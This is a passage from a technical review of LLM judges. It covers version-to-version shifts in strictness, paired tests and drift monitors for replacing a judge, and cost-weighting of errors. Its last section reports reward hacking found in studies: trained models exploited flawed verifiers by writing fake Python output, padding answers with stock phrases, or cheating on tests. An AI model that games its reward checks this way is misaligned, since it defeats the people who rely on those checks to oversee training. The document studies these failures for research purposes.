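The judges' instructions also differed between the code and computer-use studies. Mahmud's prompt warned judges not to assume that code with valid syntax was correct, but did not warn them against inventing faults. Every version of the prompt for judging a single module contained the warning about syntax, so its effect is unknown.

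Wording can move a judge toward rejection. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), notes stating that an agent's run contained a fault changed verdicts far more than notes asking the judge to check for one. On four of five datasets, claims of failure also overturned more correct verdicts than matching claims of success did. This suggests telling a judge to look for faults does less harm than telling it that there is one. None of the code-review prompts above stated that the code was faulty.

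Strict wording doesn't always produce strict verdicts. Sun and colleagues gave judges and labellers the same strict rule about unverified answers, yet most of the judges were lenient. Judges can also lean towards rejection without strict wording. The models Farrag tested had a higher false rejection rate than false acceptance rate even with the verdict-only prompt, which just asked whether the code met the requirement.

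Another possible explanation is that the judges see different evidence. A code reviewer sees the whole program, with no closing statement that the work is finished, and can find fault with almost any line. A judge of a computer-use run relies largely on the agent's own account. This would fit the shifts in Sonnet and GPT-5.4, but not GPT-4.1 mini's lenient verdicts on code.

Farrag tested whether more evidence reduces false rejection by running each program on the examples in its task description and showing the judge the results. The false rejection rate fell by 1.5 percentage points when measured with the labels before their final correction, and by 0.4 points with the final labels, which could be chance. Passing a few examples is weak evidence that a program is correct, since one with a subtle bug would often pass them too.

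Judges may reject fewer sound outputs when given stronger evidence. Farrag cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026) in which five of six judges rejected fewer acceptable patches when given official test results. Farrag also cites Zhan and colleagues (2026), who found that merely telling two judges that all tests had passed had no significant effect.

A judge that can run code may still reject a sound program without running it. Farrag let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra run Python while it reviewed 300 HumanEval programs. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, all of which ended in rejection, but in 168 of them it ran only its own corrected version of the program. It accepted no buggy programs and rejected 18% of the programs labelled correct, although some of those labels may be wrong.

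Difficulty seems to strengthen whichever bias a judge already has on a task. On Sun and colleagues' hard runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 54.5% of failures and rejected 9.3% of successes. On the 22 hardest hardware pairs, it accepted 13.6% of faulty modules and rejected 45.5% of correct ones. Part of the hardware result comes from selection, because Mahmud chose the pairs that at least half of the judges had got wrong. Most of the judges' errors were false rejections, so this selection favours modules that judges tend to reject.

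## Comparing one version of a judge with the next

When a provider releases a new version of a model, teams that use the model as a judge often switch without changing the prompt or pass mark. In tests of specific version changes, about half of the new versions gave higher average scores than the old ones, and the same change could make a judge stricter on one task and more lenient on another. These results don't support the common expectation that a new version will be stricter.

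### Whether newer versions are stricter

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals with the same prompt. The 348 proposals came from submissions to machine-learning conferences, and human reviewers had already rated their soundness. Forty-eight of them (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) formed the anchor set, the fixed items that every version scores. Two pairs of commercial models later scored the same anchors.

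Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and analysis first, then tested five more changes on student essays. The 977 essays were practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Each judge scored every essay three times.

| Change of judge | Task | Shift in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Research proposals | 0.31 SD more lenient |
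| Gemma 3 → 4 | Research proposals | 0.30 SD stricter |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | Research proposals | 0.65 SD more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Research proposals | 0.45 SD stricter |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro | Research proposals | 0.42 SD more lenient |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | ENEM essays | 45 points more lenient |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | ENEM essays | 133 points stricter |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | ENEM essays | 19 points stricter |
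| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | ENEM essays | 125 points more lenient |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | ENEM essays | 71 points stricter |

(SD is the standard deviation of the scores that the two versions gave. The proposal figures are for the anchor set.)

The average score rose in five of the ten comparisons and fell in the other five. One comparison isn't strictly a version change, because DeepSeek Flash and Pro are a cheaper and a larger model of the same generation. The evidence for Gemma's shift is weak, because its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.61 SD and the shift on 220 other proposals was only 0.11 SD, which could be chance. Qwen's shift was almost the same on those proposals (0.33 SD) as on the anchors.

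All five essay shifts were larger than chance would likely produce. Sunkavalli checked this by randomly swapping the old and new scores of individual essays and recording the largest shift in any pair. Each real shift was larger than the one recorded in 99% of these random trials. The models all ran on one hosting platform, so a change in the platform's software could have contributed to the shifts.

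The Claude Sonnet results show that one change between versions is a poor guide to the next. Version 4.5 was more lenient than 4, but version 4.6 was stricter than both. Sonnet 4.6 also moved further from the human marks, from 56 points below them on average to 189 below. Nova 2 Lite moved closer to them, from 148 points below to 23 below.

Whether a new version is stricter or more lenient than the last can also depend on what it is grading. Sunkavalli ran most of the same judges on English school essays that trained raters had marked. Sonnet 4.6 was more lenient than Sonnet 4.5 on these essays by about 3% of the score range, but stricter on the Portuguese essays by 13%. The English comparison is less reliable because rewording the prompt considerably changed how the judges ranked by strictness.

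A team that tracked only the correlation between judge and human scores would have missed these shifts. Sonnet's correlation with the human scores barely changed, from 0.51 before the 133-point drop to 0.53 after it, because correlation is unaffected by a constant offset. Weighted kappa, which is affected by offsets, fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

### Better discrimination or a moved bar

A new version of a judge may give lower average scores because it is stricter or because it catches more defects, and only the error rates can show which. Sun and colleagues tested several successive versions on the same computer-use runs. Their results give values for each version's discrimination (d′) and strictness (c, which is negative if the judge is lenient).

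| Judge | FAR | FRR | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 81.0% | 2.35 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 12.1% | 13.2% | 87.4% | 2.29 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 83.9% | 2.03 | +0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 12.7% | 87.1% | 2.27 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 89.5% | 2.56 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.0% | 4.5% | 83.3% | 2.34 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.2% | 3.4% | 87.0% | 2.66 | −0.50 |
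| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.2% | 4.3% | 87.8% | 2.62 | −0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.3% | 7.3% | 89.5% | 2.61 | −0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 89.7% | 2.57 | −0.06 |

On a set of this size, the margin of error is about ±0.15 for a change in c and ±0.3 for a change in d′. These margins assume that the two versions' errors are independent. Since every judge saw the same runs, a paired analysis of the individual verdicts would probably give narrower margins.

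From GPT-4o to GPT-5, accuracy rose by more than six points, but discrimination (d′) didn't rise. The gain came from moving a lenient acceptance threshold to the middle. With its threshold at the midpoint, GPT-4o would have had a balanced accuracy of about 88%, slightly above GPT-5's 87.4%. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption of equal variance. With Cacioli's slopes of 0.78 and 1.18, GPT-5's discrimination would be 0.23 lower than GPT-4o's or 0.06 higher. Because GPT-5 is less lenient, a prompt tightened to offset GPT-4o's leniency might make it too strict.

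GPT-5.2 was stricter than GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 was more lenient than GPT-5.2. The three shifts in c from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 are the only changes between adjacent versions in the table that clearly exceed the margin of error. The shift from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was even larger on the hard subset, where GPT-4o accepted 83% of the failed runs and rejected 9% of the successful ones, while GPT-5 accepted 35% and rejected 57%.

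Between Gemini Flash 2.5 and 3, the false acceptance rate fell by about six points and the false rejection rate didn't rise. This suggests that the newer version is better at telling sound outputs from weak ones and nearly as lenient. The estimated gain in d′, which measures that ability, is 0.32, about as large as its margin of error. Neither measure changed detectably between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8.

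The change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is a useful test because three studies include it. On computer-use runs, GPT-5.5 rejected fewer successes and accepted about as many failures, so it was no stricter. On the research proposals, the average anchor score fell from 5.96 to 5.25. Scores on the 220 other proposals fell by 0.73 SD, and at a pass mark of 6 the two versions gave different verdicts on a third of them. The gap between sound and flawed anchors narrowed slightly, from 3.52 to 3.11 SD, so better discrimination doesn't explain the lower scores.

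*Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested judges on the quality of written requirements. GPT-5.5 caught a median of 30% of problems, down from 40% for GPT-5.4. Its false acceptance rate was therefore higher, whereas stricter scoring would usually lower it. In the same study, GPT-5 caught many more problems than GPT-4o but had a higher false rejection rate (24%, up from 15%), which matches the computer-use results for those two models.

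Newer or larger models aren't always better at telling good outputs from bad ones either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared four successive MiniMax releases and four sizes of Qwen3 on four datasets, mostly by asking which of two answers was better. Adjacent MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points in accuracy, and none of those differences was reliable. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Both were between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, and the larger of these two gains was from 46% to 62% accuracy. On two of the four datasets, the 32B model scored no better than the 1.7B one.

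A new version may also object to different things, even when its average score barely moves. Zhang and Yang had another model compare the explanations that old and new versions gave for the same proposal. Among proposals whose score moved by at least a point, the explanation was the same in substance for 46% with Qwen, 19% with Gemma and 16% with Mistral. In the rest, the new version usually cited different defects. These percentages are rough because no person checked the comparisons. Qwen 3.6 also listed more defects per proposal than Qwen 3.5 but still gave higher scores, so a longer list of defects isn't a sign of a stricter judge.

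### Three ways a scoring scale can change

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score with a simple model:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z stands for the judge's assessments of an output on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is a constant, and g converts the total into a score. The weights, the constant and g can each change between model versions.

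If only b changes, the zero point moves. Every output rises or falls by the same amount before conversion, so the order of the outputs stays the same. A table that maps old scores to new ones can then correct for the difference.

If the weights w change, the order of the outputs can change too. Suppose the old version adds soundness and novelty equally, while the new one counts soundness double. A proposal with 6 for soundness and 2 for novelty and a proposal with 4 for each both get 8 from the old version, but the new version gives them 14 and 12. No table can convert the old scores to the new ones, because 8 would have to become both 14 and 12.

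If g becomes nearly flat, the judge loses resolution and gives almost every output the same score. Mistral Small 3.2 did this, giving the same score to 93% of the 300 proposals outside the anchor set. Its higher average is therefore a poor description of what changed.

The model's output still depended on the content of the proposals. Its explanations were specific to each one, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for flawed anchors than for sound ones, which its predecessor didn't. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. On 48 code-review items, the same version's scores didn't collapse. It was 0.79 SD more lenient than its predecessor but separated sound code from buggy code nearly as well, so a test on code alone would have missed that it was useless for judging proposals.

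Between versions, Qwen's scores mostly shifted by a similar amount across proposals, while Gemma changed how it ranked them. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. These shifts nearly cancel in the average.

Gemma's change looks like an improvement for someone who wants accurate verdicts. The gap between its scores for sound and flawed anchors grew from 1.0 to 3.9 SD, and Gemma 4's scores followed the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than any of the other five open-weight judges' scores did. The change is a problem only for someone comparing new scores with old ones. Qwen's gap also grew, from 1.9 to 3.2 SD, so its leniency came with a better ability to tell sound anchors from flawed ones. These gaps are imprecise because there were only 12 anchors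 of each kind.

### Whether the new version simply knows more

A new version might score differently because it knows more about the subject, or because it saw some of the papers in training. If so, giving both versions the same facts should bring their scores closer. To test this, Zhang and Yang had a third model extract about six neutral facts from each proposal, and gave both versions the same list. As a control, they gave both versions a placebo list of general facts about the research area.

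The real facts narrowed the gap between versions by 0.06 SD (95% interval −0.04 to 0.16). The placebo facts narrowed it more, by 0.17 SD for Qwen and 0.11 SD for Gemma, although only the Qwen result was clearly above zero. Any effect therefore seems to come from adding text to the prompt, whatever the text contains.

The test doesn't rule out every difference in knowledge. The neutral facts overlapped with only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had found. Lists of likely defects overlapped with 29% and narrowed the gap for Qwen, but they didn't narrow it when Zhang and Yang repeated the test on Mistral. Evidence chosen by experts might do better.

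When sound proposals came with a list of defects taken from a different proposal, Qwen 3.5 lowered their scores by 0.95 points on average and Qwen 3.6 by only 0.30, a difference that matters for false rejection. If a judge's prompt normally includes reviewers' notes or another model's comments, the anchor items should include them too.

### Replacing a judge

A team can check a replacement in five steps:

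1. Pin both versions, using a dated release or a fixed weights file.
2. Score one anchor set with both, using the same prompt and settings.
3. Run each version twice to see how much its verdicts vary on their own.
4. Compare the FARs and FRRs with a paired test.
5. Keep the old version, recalibrate the new one, or rescore old outputs with the new one.

Pinning a judge to a dated release matters because a provider can change the model behind a general name. But the provider can still change how it runs a dated release, or withdraw it. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 midway through the study, and found out when all 12 requests failed in a repeated check that sent the same 12 essays to every judge. It is therefore safest to score the anchors with the old version, and save its full replies, before a replacement is due.

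The full replies also help separate a change in judgment from a change in formatting. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* describes debate software that counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A. If a pointwise judge's software counts unreadable replies as acceptances, a new version that produces more of them will look more lenient. The comparison should therefore include the share of each version's replies that the software could read.

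**The anchor set.** The anchors should come from the task the judge will do, but even then they can misstate the shift between versions. In Zhang and Yang's tests, the anchors overstated Gemma's shift and understated GPT-5.5's. Scoring a random sample of recent outputs with both versions shows whether the anchors are representative. The sample needs no labels if the aim is only to count changed verdicts.

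Detecting a shift in average score takes far fewer items than measuring error rates. Sunkavalli found that 20 anchor essays, scored by both versions, were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point Opus shift took about 100.

Resampling alone changed 6–9% of verdicts in the tests by Sun and colleagues, so a new version that disagrees with the old one on 8% of outputs may not judge any differently. Rankings are noisier. When Zhang and Yang used Qwen's scores to pick the best 30% of proposals, changing the version replaced 37% of the selection, but running the same version twice replaced 24–29%, so most of the turnover was noise.

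*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the same idea to test fine-tuned models. Two samples from an unchanged model should show no difference, so the tester can use the size of any difference that does appear to decide how much to discount. Kaplan also notes that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison of another model, as long as those biases stay the same. Replacing the judge partway through breaks that condition.

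**The paired test.** Because both versions score the same anchors, the test can ignore every item on which they agree. Suppose there are 200 defective anchors, of which the old version accepts 30 and the new one 18:

| | New version accepts | New version rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version accepts** | 13 | 17 |
| **Old version rejects** | 5 | 165 |

The verdicts differ on 22 items, and on 17 of these only the old version made the error. If the versions were equally likely to make it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.7% of the time (exact McNemar test), which is fairly clear evidence of a difference. Treating the two rates as coming from separate samples, rather than pairing the verdicts by item, would leave the difference doubtful, with a p-value of about 0.06.

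The sound anchors need their own test. Suppose that, out of 200, only the old version rejects 5 and only the new version rejects 9. The estimated rise in FRR is 2 percentage points, and the split could easily be chance (p = 0.42). That isn't evidence that the FRR stayed the same. With *x* items that only the new version gets wrong, *y* that only the old one gets wrong, and *n* items in all, the 95% margin for the change is approximately:

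margin = 1.96 × √(*x* + *y* − (*x* − *y*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

The margin of error here is 3.7 points, so the FRR may have risen by as much as 5.7 points or fallen by as much as 1.7. If a rise of 5 points would be unacceptable, the team needs to add sound anchors before it switches.

If the confidence intervals for the change in each error rate rule out a rise larger than the team can tolerate, the new version can replace the old one with the same pass mark. If one rate has fallen and the other has risen, the judge has probably become stricter or more lenient, and recalibration may fix it. If both have risen, the old version is better for this task.

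Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls that looks at the scores themselves. It asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of the scores are the same, or sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart | Don't use the new version |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's rankings agree with its own rerun | Rescore, or keep the old version |
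| Has only the zero point moved? | The versions' accept-or-reject verdicts differ on more than 10% of anchors | Recalibrate |

The thresholds are conventions, which Zhang and Yang formalized after seeing some of their data. They then fixed two, the 0.30 SD gap and the 10% disagreement, and applied them to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. The result for both pairs was to recalibrate. But the rankings from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed less with each other than with their own reruns, so under the audit's second question the result would have been to rescore. Small changes in order seem so common that a threshold for how much change is tolerable would be more useful than a yes-or-no check.

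Results from a small audit can also be unstable. When Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, the 0.30 SD threshold flagged the collapsed Mistral judge only about half the time. Counting how often the most common score appears was much more reliable. They suggest using at least 24 anchors, including both sound and flawed ones, and running a larger check whenever a result is close to a threshold. The 10% threshold also doesn't show whether the changed verdicts are better or worse, so the paired test of error rates should come first.

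Recalibration helps most when only the zero point has moved. Zhang and Yang used the anchors to convert GPT-5.4's scores to GPT-5.5's scale. This cut the share of proposals that one version passed and the other failed from 33% to 19%. For Gemma, the unconverted old scores predicted the new ones better than any conversion they tried.

Sunkavalli tested recalibration against human marks, using Nova Lite and a pass mark of 600. Measured against those marks, the judge at first wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Adjusting its scores by their average difference from the human marks on 100 anchor essays changed these figures to 10% and 16%. Total errors fell from about 57% to 26%, but the judge went from very strict to somewhat lenient. A recalibrated judge therefore needs to be tested on labelled items that were not used to set the adjustment.

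When the ranking has changed and the team needs to compare old outputs with new ones, rescoring is safer because the new judge can otherwise create a false trend. Switching to a model from another family calls for at least as much care, since in Zhang and Yang's data this usually changed the ranking more than a new version did.

### Changes that nobody announces

The five steps assume the team knows when the judge changes. In a live product, the team may first notice a falling pass rate, which could mean that the product has become worse or the judge stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a way to tell which.

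The method inserts anchor items, which have fixed human labels, into the stream of live outputs, for example one after every five. The current judge scores each anchor, and the software records the gap between that score and the human label. The anchors aren't new outputs, so a change in the product can't affect these gaps, and a shift in them means the judge has changed.

Running a significance test after each anchor produces many false alarms because the test is repeated so many times. In Li's simulations, a standard test on a rolling window raised an alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

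Li uses a running bet instead. A total starts at 1, and each new anchor multiplies it. To detect a stricter judge, the multiplier is:

1 + λ × (q − g)

Here g is the latest gap, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, q is the average gap when monitoring began, and λ is the size of the bet, set from earlier gaps only. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the total doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. A second total tracks bets that the judge has become more lenient. With five scoring criteria there are ten totals, so raising an alarm when any of them reaches 100 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 10%.

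If the judge has become stricter, g tends to fall below q and the total grows. For example, if every anchor multiplied the total by 1.05, the total would pass 100 after 95 anchors. With one anchor for every five live outputs, that would take 475 live outputs.

A separate monitor checks the live outputs for a drop in quality. If only that monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the alarm to the product. If the anchors also trigger an alarm, either earlier or within a set number of outputs afterwards, it attributes both to the judge. The method waits because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of live outputs and can trigger the quality monitor first.

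Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, drawn from two datasets with human ratings. One test used a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on nearly every criterion. With 200 anchors and one anchor per five outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 streams from one dataset and in 50 of 60 from the other. With 50 anchors and one per twenty outputs, it detected the change in 7% of streams. It never wrongly attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy test of attribution, because the quality monitor checks only for falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them.

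A harder test kept the same model but prompted it to score more strictly. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the method correctly attributed the change in scores to the judge in 110 of 120 streams from the first dataset and in all 120 from the second. With too few anchors, the method can be wrong more often than right. In a simulation of a stricter judge with 50 anchors and one anchor per twenty outputs, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams.

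Even with 200 anchors, detection was slow. The median delay on the first dataset was 370 outputs for the stricter prompt and about 500 for the lenient model, which could therefore accept many bad outputs before the alarm. The quality monitor also missed about a third of the real drops in quality on that dataset. When the product and the judge both change, the method reports only the change in the judge, and the team then has to check the product again. The anchor alarm can also mislead if the team's standards have changed since people labelled the anchors, because the judge may be right to disagree with an outdated label.

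## Weighing the two errors by what they cost

When a new judge makes fewer false acceptances than the old one but more false rejections, the error rates alone don't determine which is better. That also depends on how many sound and defective outputs the judge will evaluate and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Expected cost

With *b* for the base rate, a judge falsely accepts a share (1 − *b*) × FAR of all outputs and falsely rejects a share *b* × FRR. Multiplying each share by the cost of the error gives:

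expected cost per output = (1 − *b*) × FAR × C_FA + *b* × FRR × C_FR

C_FA is the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection. Each measures how much worse the outcome is after the wrong verdict than it would have been after the right verdict on the same output. When both costs are set to 1, the formula gives the share of verdicts that are wrong, so choosing a judge by its accuracy assumes that the two errors cost the same.

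Judge A from the earlier example has an FAR of 30% and an FRR of 5%, and judge B has the reverse. Over 1,000 outputs, 90% of them sound, choosing B instead of A prevents 25 false acceptances but adds 225 false rejections, or nine for each false acceptance prevented. B is the better choice only if a false acceptance does more than nine times as much harm as a false rejection.

For any lenient judge A and stricter judge B, the break-even cost ratio is:

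C_FA ÷ C_FR = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (FRR of B − FRR of A) ÷ (FAR of A − FAR of B)

The last two terms cancel for this pair, which leaves *b* ÷ (1 − *b*). This ratio is 9 at a base rate of 90%, 1 at 50% and 1/9 at 10%. A team can also skip the judge and either accept everything or reject everything. The table shows which option has the lowest cost for each range of C_FA ÷ C_FR.

| Base rate | Accept everything | Judge A | Judge B | Reject everything |
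|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | below 0.64 | 0.64 to 9 | 9 to 126 | above 126 |
| 50% | below 0.07 | 0.07 to 1 | 1 to 14 | above 14 |
| 10% | below 0.008 | 0.008 to 0.11 | 0.11 to 1.6 | above 1.6 |

These limits are imprecise because the test set has only 100 sound and 100 defective outputs. If the two judges' errors are independent, the break-even ratio of 9 has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 16.

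Apart from any errors it makes, a judge costs money to run on each output. Sun and colleagues concluded that the judges accurate enough to trust on computer-use runs were too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training needs. They trained two smaller judges that cost 30 to 60 times less to run.

### A threshold for judges that give probabilities

Some judges give a probability *p* that an output is sound. Accepting the output then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × C_FR. Accepting is cheaper when:

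*p* > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_FR)

The threshold is 0.9 if a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad. A threshold of 0.98, like the one at which Yue and Vance's judge rejected "Rome", makes sense only if a false acceptance is 49 times as bad.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the outputs given a probability of 0.9 are sound. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 to a group of outputs of which only 70% are sound. With a cost ratio of 9, the rule accepts them at an average cost of 2.7 false rejections per output, when rejecting them would have cost 0.7.

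Testers can get a probability by comparing the chances that the model assigns to its two possible verdict words. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, does this with pairs such as "safe" and "unsafe". A model that gives 0.6 to "safe" and 0.2 to "unsafe" gets a score of 0.75 for "safe". This calculation doesn't ensure that the score matches how often the model is right, so testers have to check it against labelled outputs. The search judges tested by Yu and colleagues would fail this check, because their confidence averaged above 95% even when they were wrong.

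The threshold rule doesn't include the base rate because a calibrated probability already accounts for it. Probabilities calibrated on a test set therefore need adjusting if the base rate in use is different. For example, if half of the test outputs were sound but 90% of the outputs in use are, the odds of soundness are nine times higher in use, and a score of 0.5 should become 0.9.

Judges A and B give only verdicts, but signal detection theory shows where their bars should be. If its assumptions hold, the cheapest criterion is:

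c = ln((1 − *b*) ÷ *b* × C_FA ÷ C_FR) ÷ d′

At a base rate of 90%, A's bar is ideal for a cost ratio of about 2.7 and B's for a ratio of about 30. At the break-even ratio of 9, the ideal bar is midway between the two. A judge with the same d′ and that bar would cost about 20% less than either A or B, so moving a judge's bar can reduce costs more than choosing between two judges whose bars are badly placed.

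### Release checks and repeated attempts

In a release check, a false acceptance can expose every user to a fault, while a false rejection usually just delays the release and takes up an engineer's time. That favours a strict judge, but small error rates add up when one decision depends on many verdicts. Suppose a gate blocks a new version if the judge rejects any of 20 test outputs. With a false rejection rate of 5% and independent errors, the gate would block a flawless version 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Blocking only after four or more rejections would reduce this to 1.6%, but could let through a version with up to three faults.

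The same arithmetic applies to false acceptances when an agent keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. If 20 answers are all defective and the FAR is 5%, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is also 64%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires an FAR below about 0.26%.

Allowing more attempts doesn't solve this problem. Suppose only 5% of an agent's attempts at a hard task are sound, and the agent stops at the first one the judge accepts. The accepted answer is then sound 42% of the time with judge B and 14% of the time with judge A, however many attempts the agent is allowed. B's high FRR only means that the agent needs more attempts, an average of 12 compared with 3 for A. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Stroebl and colleagues that found a similar ceiling on accuracy for programs checked by unit tests.

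Independence is a strong assumption. If the 20 answers are nearly identical, the judge will probably accept all of them or none, and the risk stays close to 5%. An agent that changes its approach after each rejection may find a weakness faster than it would by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an audit in which an attacker got a program repair known to be wrong past the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks with one attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts.

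### Rewards that a model learns from

A model in training makes far more than 20 attempts and learns from the verdicts. In a common method, the model writes several answers to a question, a verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The verifier can be an LLM judge, a set of tests or a rule that compares answers with a key. Findings differ on how much harm each error does.

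*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses random errors, which don't depend on what the answer contains. Their theory predicts that a model trained with such errors improves if Youden's J (1 − FAR − FRR) is positive and gets worse if it is negative. They tested this by flipping rewards at random while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

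| FAR | FRR | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

At the same J of 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections, but the difference is only 1.4 percentage points and may depend on how good the model already is. In the theory, the learning signal is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. At the start of this training, about 87% of answers were wrong. The verifier that made only false rejections would have accepted about 4% of all answers, and the one that made only false acceptances about 74%. Rewards vary less with the first verifier, so its signal is more than twice as strong. If the model were right 87% of the time, the second verifier would give the stronger signal.

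Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can tolerate many random errors. When they reversed all the test results for a random 20% of answer groups, an 8-billion-parameter model scored within one percentage point of the same model trained without errors, although the 95% interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points. They also tried unequal error rates, but their design couldn't show which error is worse. In each affected group, they marked either all the right answers wrong or all the wrong answers right. Both changes give every answer in the group the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it.

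**Errors a model can exploit.** Real verifiers make systematic errors, which a model can learn to cause or avoid. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added such errors to a perfect checker of sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a common format, the model stopped using that format and learned the task a little later.

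False acceptances did lasting damage. With a correct checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write imitation Python code with made-up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The false acceptance rate (FAR) was very low at the start of training because the untrained model rarely used the word.

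LLM judges can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a judge that accepted answers opening with typical reasoning phrases, and eventually 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". Plesner and colleagues also used two judges as verifiers, both of which accepted more than 90% of the correct programs. The model trained with the smaller judge still peaked at a score of only 0.70, compared with 0.87 for the larger judge and 0.90 for real tests. These were single runs, but they suggest that a low false rejection rate isn't enough.

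False acceptances did little harm when Zhang trained a small model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred extra ones. Many programs that earned reward under the original tests failed the extra ones, and about half of those programs were actually wrong. The model trained on the extra tests finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and they didn't become more common with training. Zhang's result covers 400 training steps and models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the tests.

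**False rejections can do lasting harm.** *TinyV* (2025) adds a small model to recheck answers rejected by a rule, because such rules often miss correct answers that are worded differently. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers in that study were correct, and fixing those errors raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. This conflicts with the finding that false rejections only delay learning. In Yue and Vance's experiment, which also rewarded "I don't know", training with a strict judge led the model to stop giving answers it knew. False rejections may therefore do the most harm when the model has an easier way to earn a reward.

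Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that whether the model being trained can find and repeat a false acceptance matters more than how common the error is at first. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Still, it shows that a fixed C_FA is a poor guide for a reward signal, because a false acceptance may have no effect or may become the model's standard answer.

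An FAR measured before training can also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge's FAR rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers became stronger. They recommend measuring both error rates on outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end of training.

When a judge filters training data in a single pass, the model can't adapt to the judge. If data is plentiful, discarding a sound example does little harm, which favours a strict judge. Even a few false acceptances may matter, though. Gupta and Joshi describe six models trained on example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated on the tests. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models that weren't trained on the examples also learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off.

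### Search collections and marking

In a search test collection, the judge's labels determine which search system scores best. How much an error affects that comparison depends on which systems returned the document. Accepting an irrelevant document barely matters if all of them ranked it equally highly, but if only one did, that system's score is inflated relative to the others.

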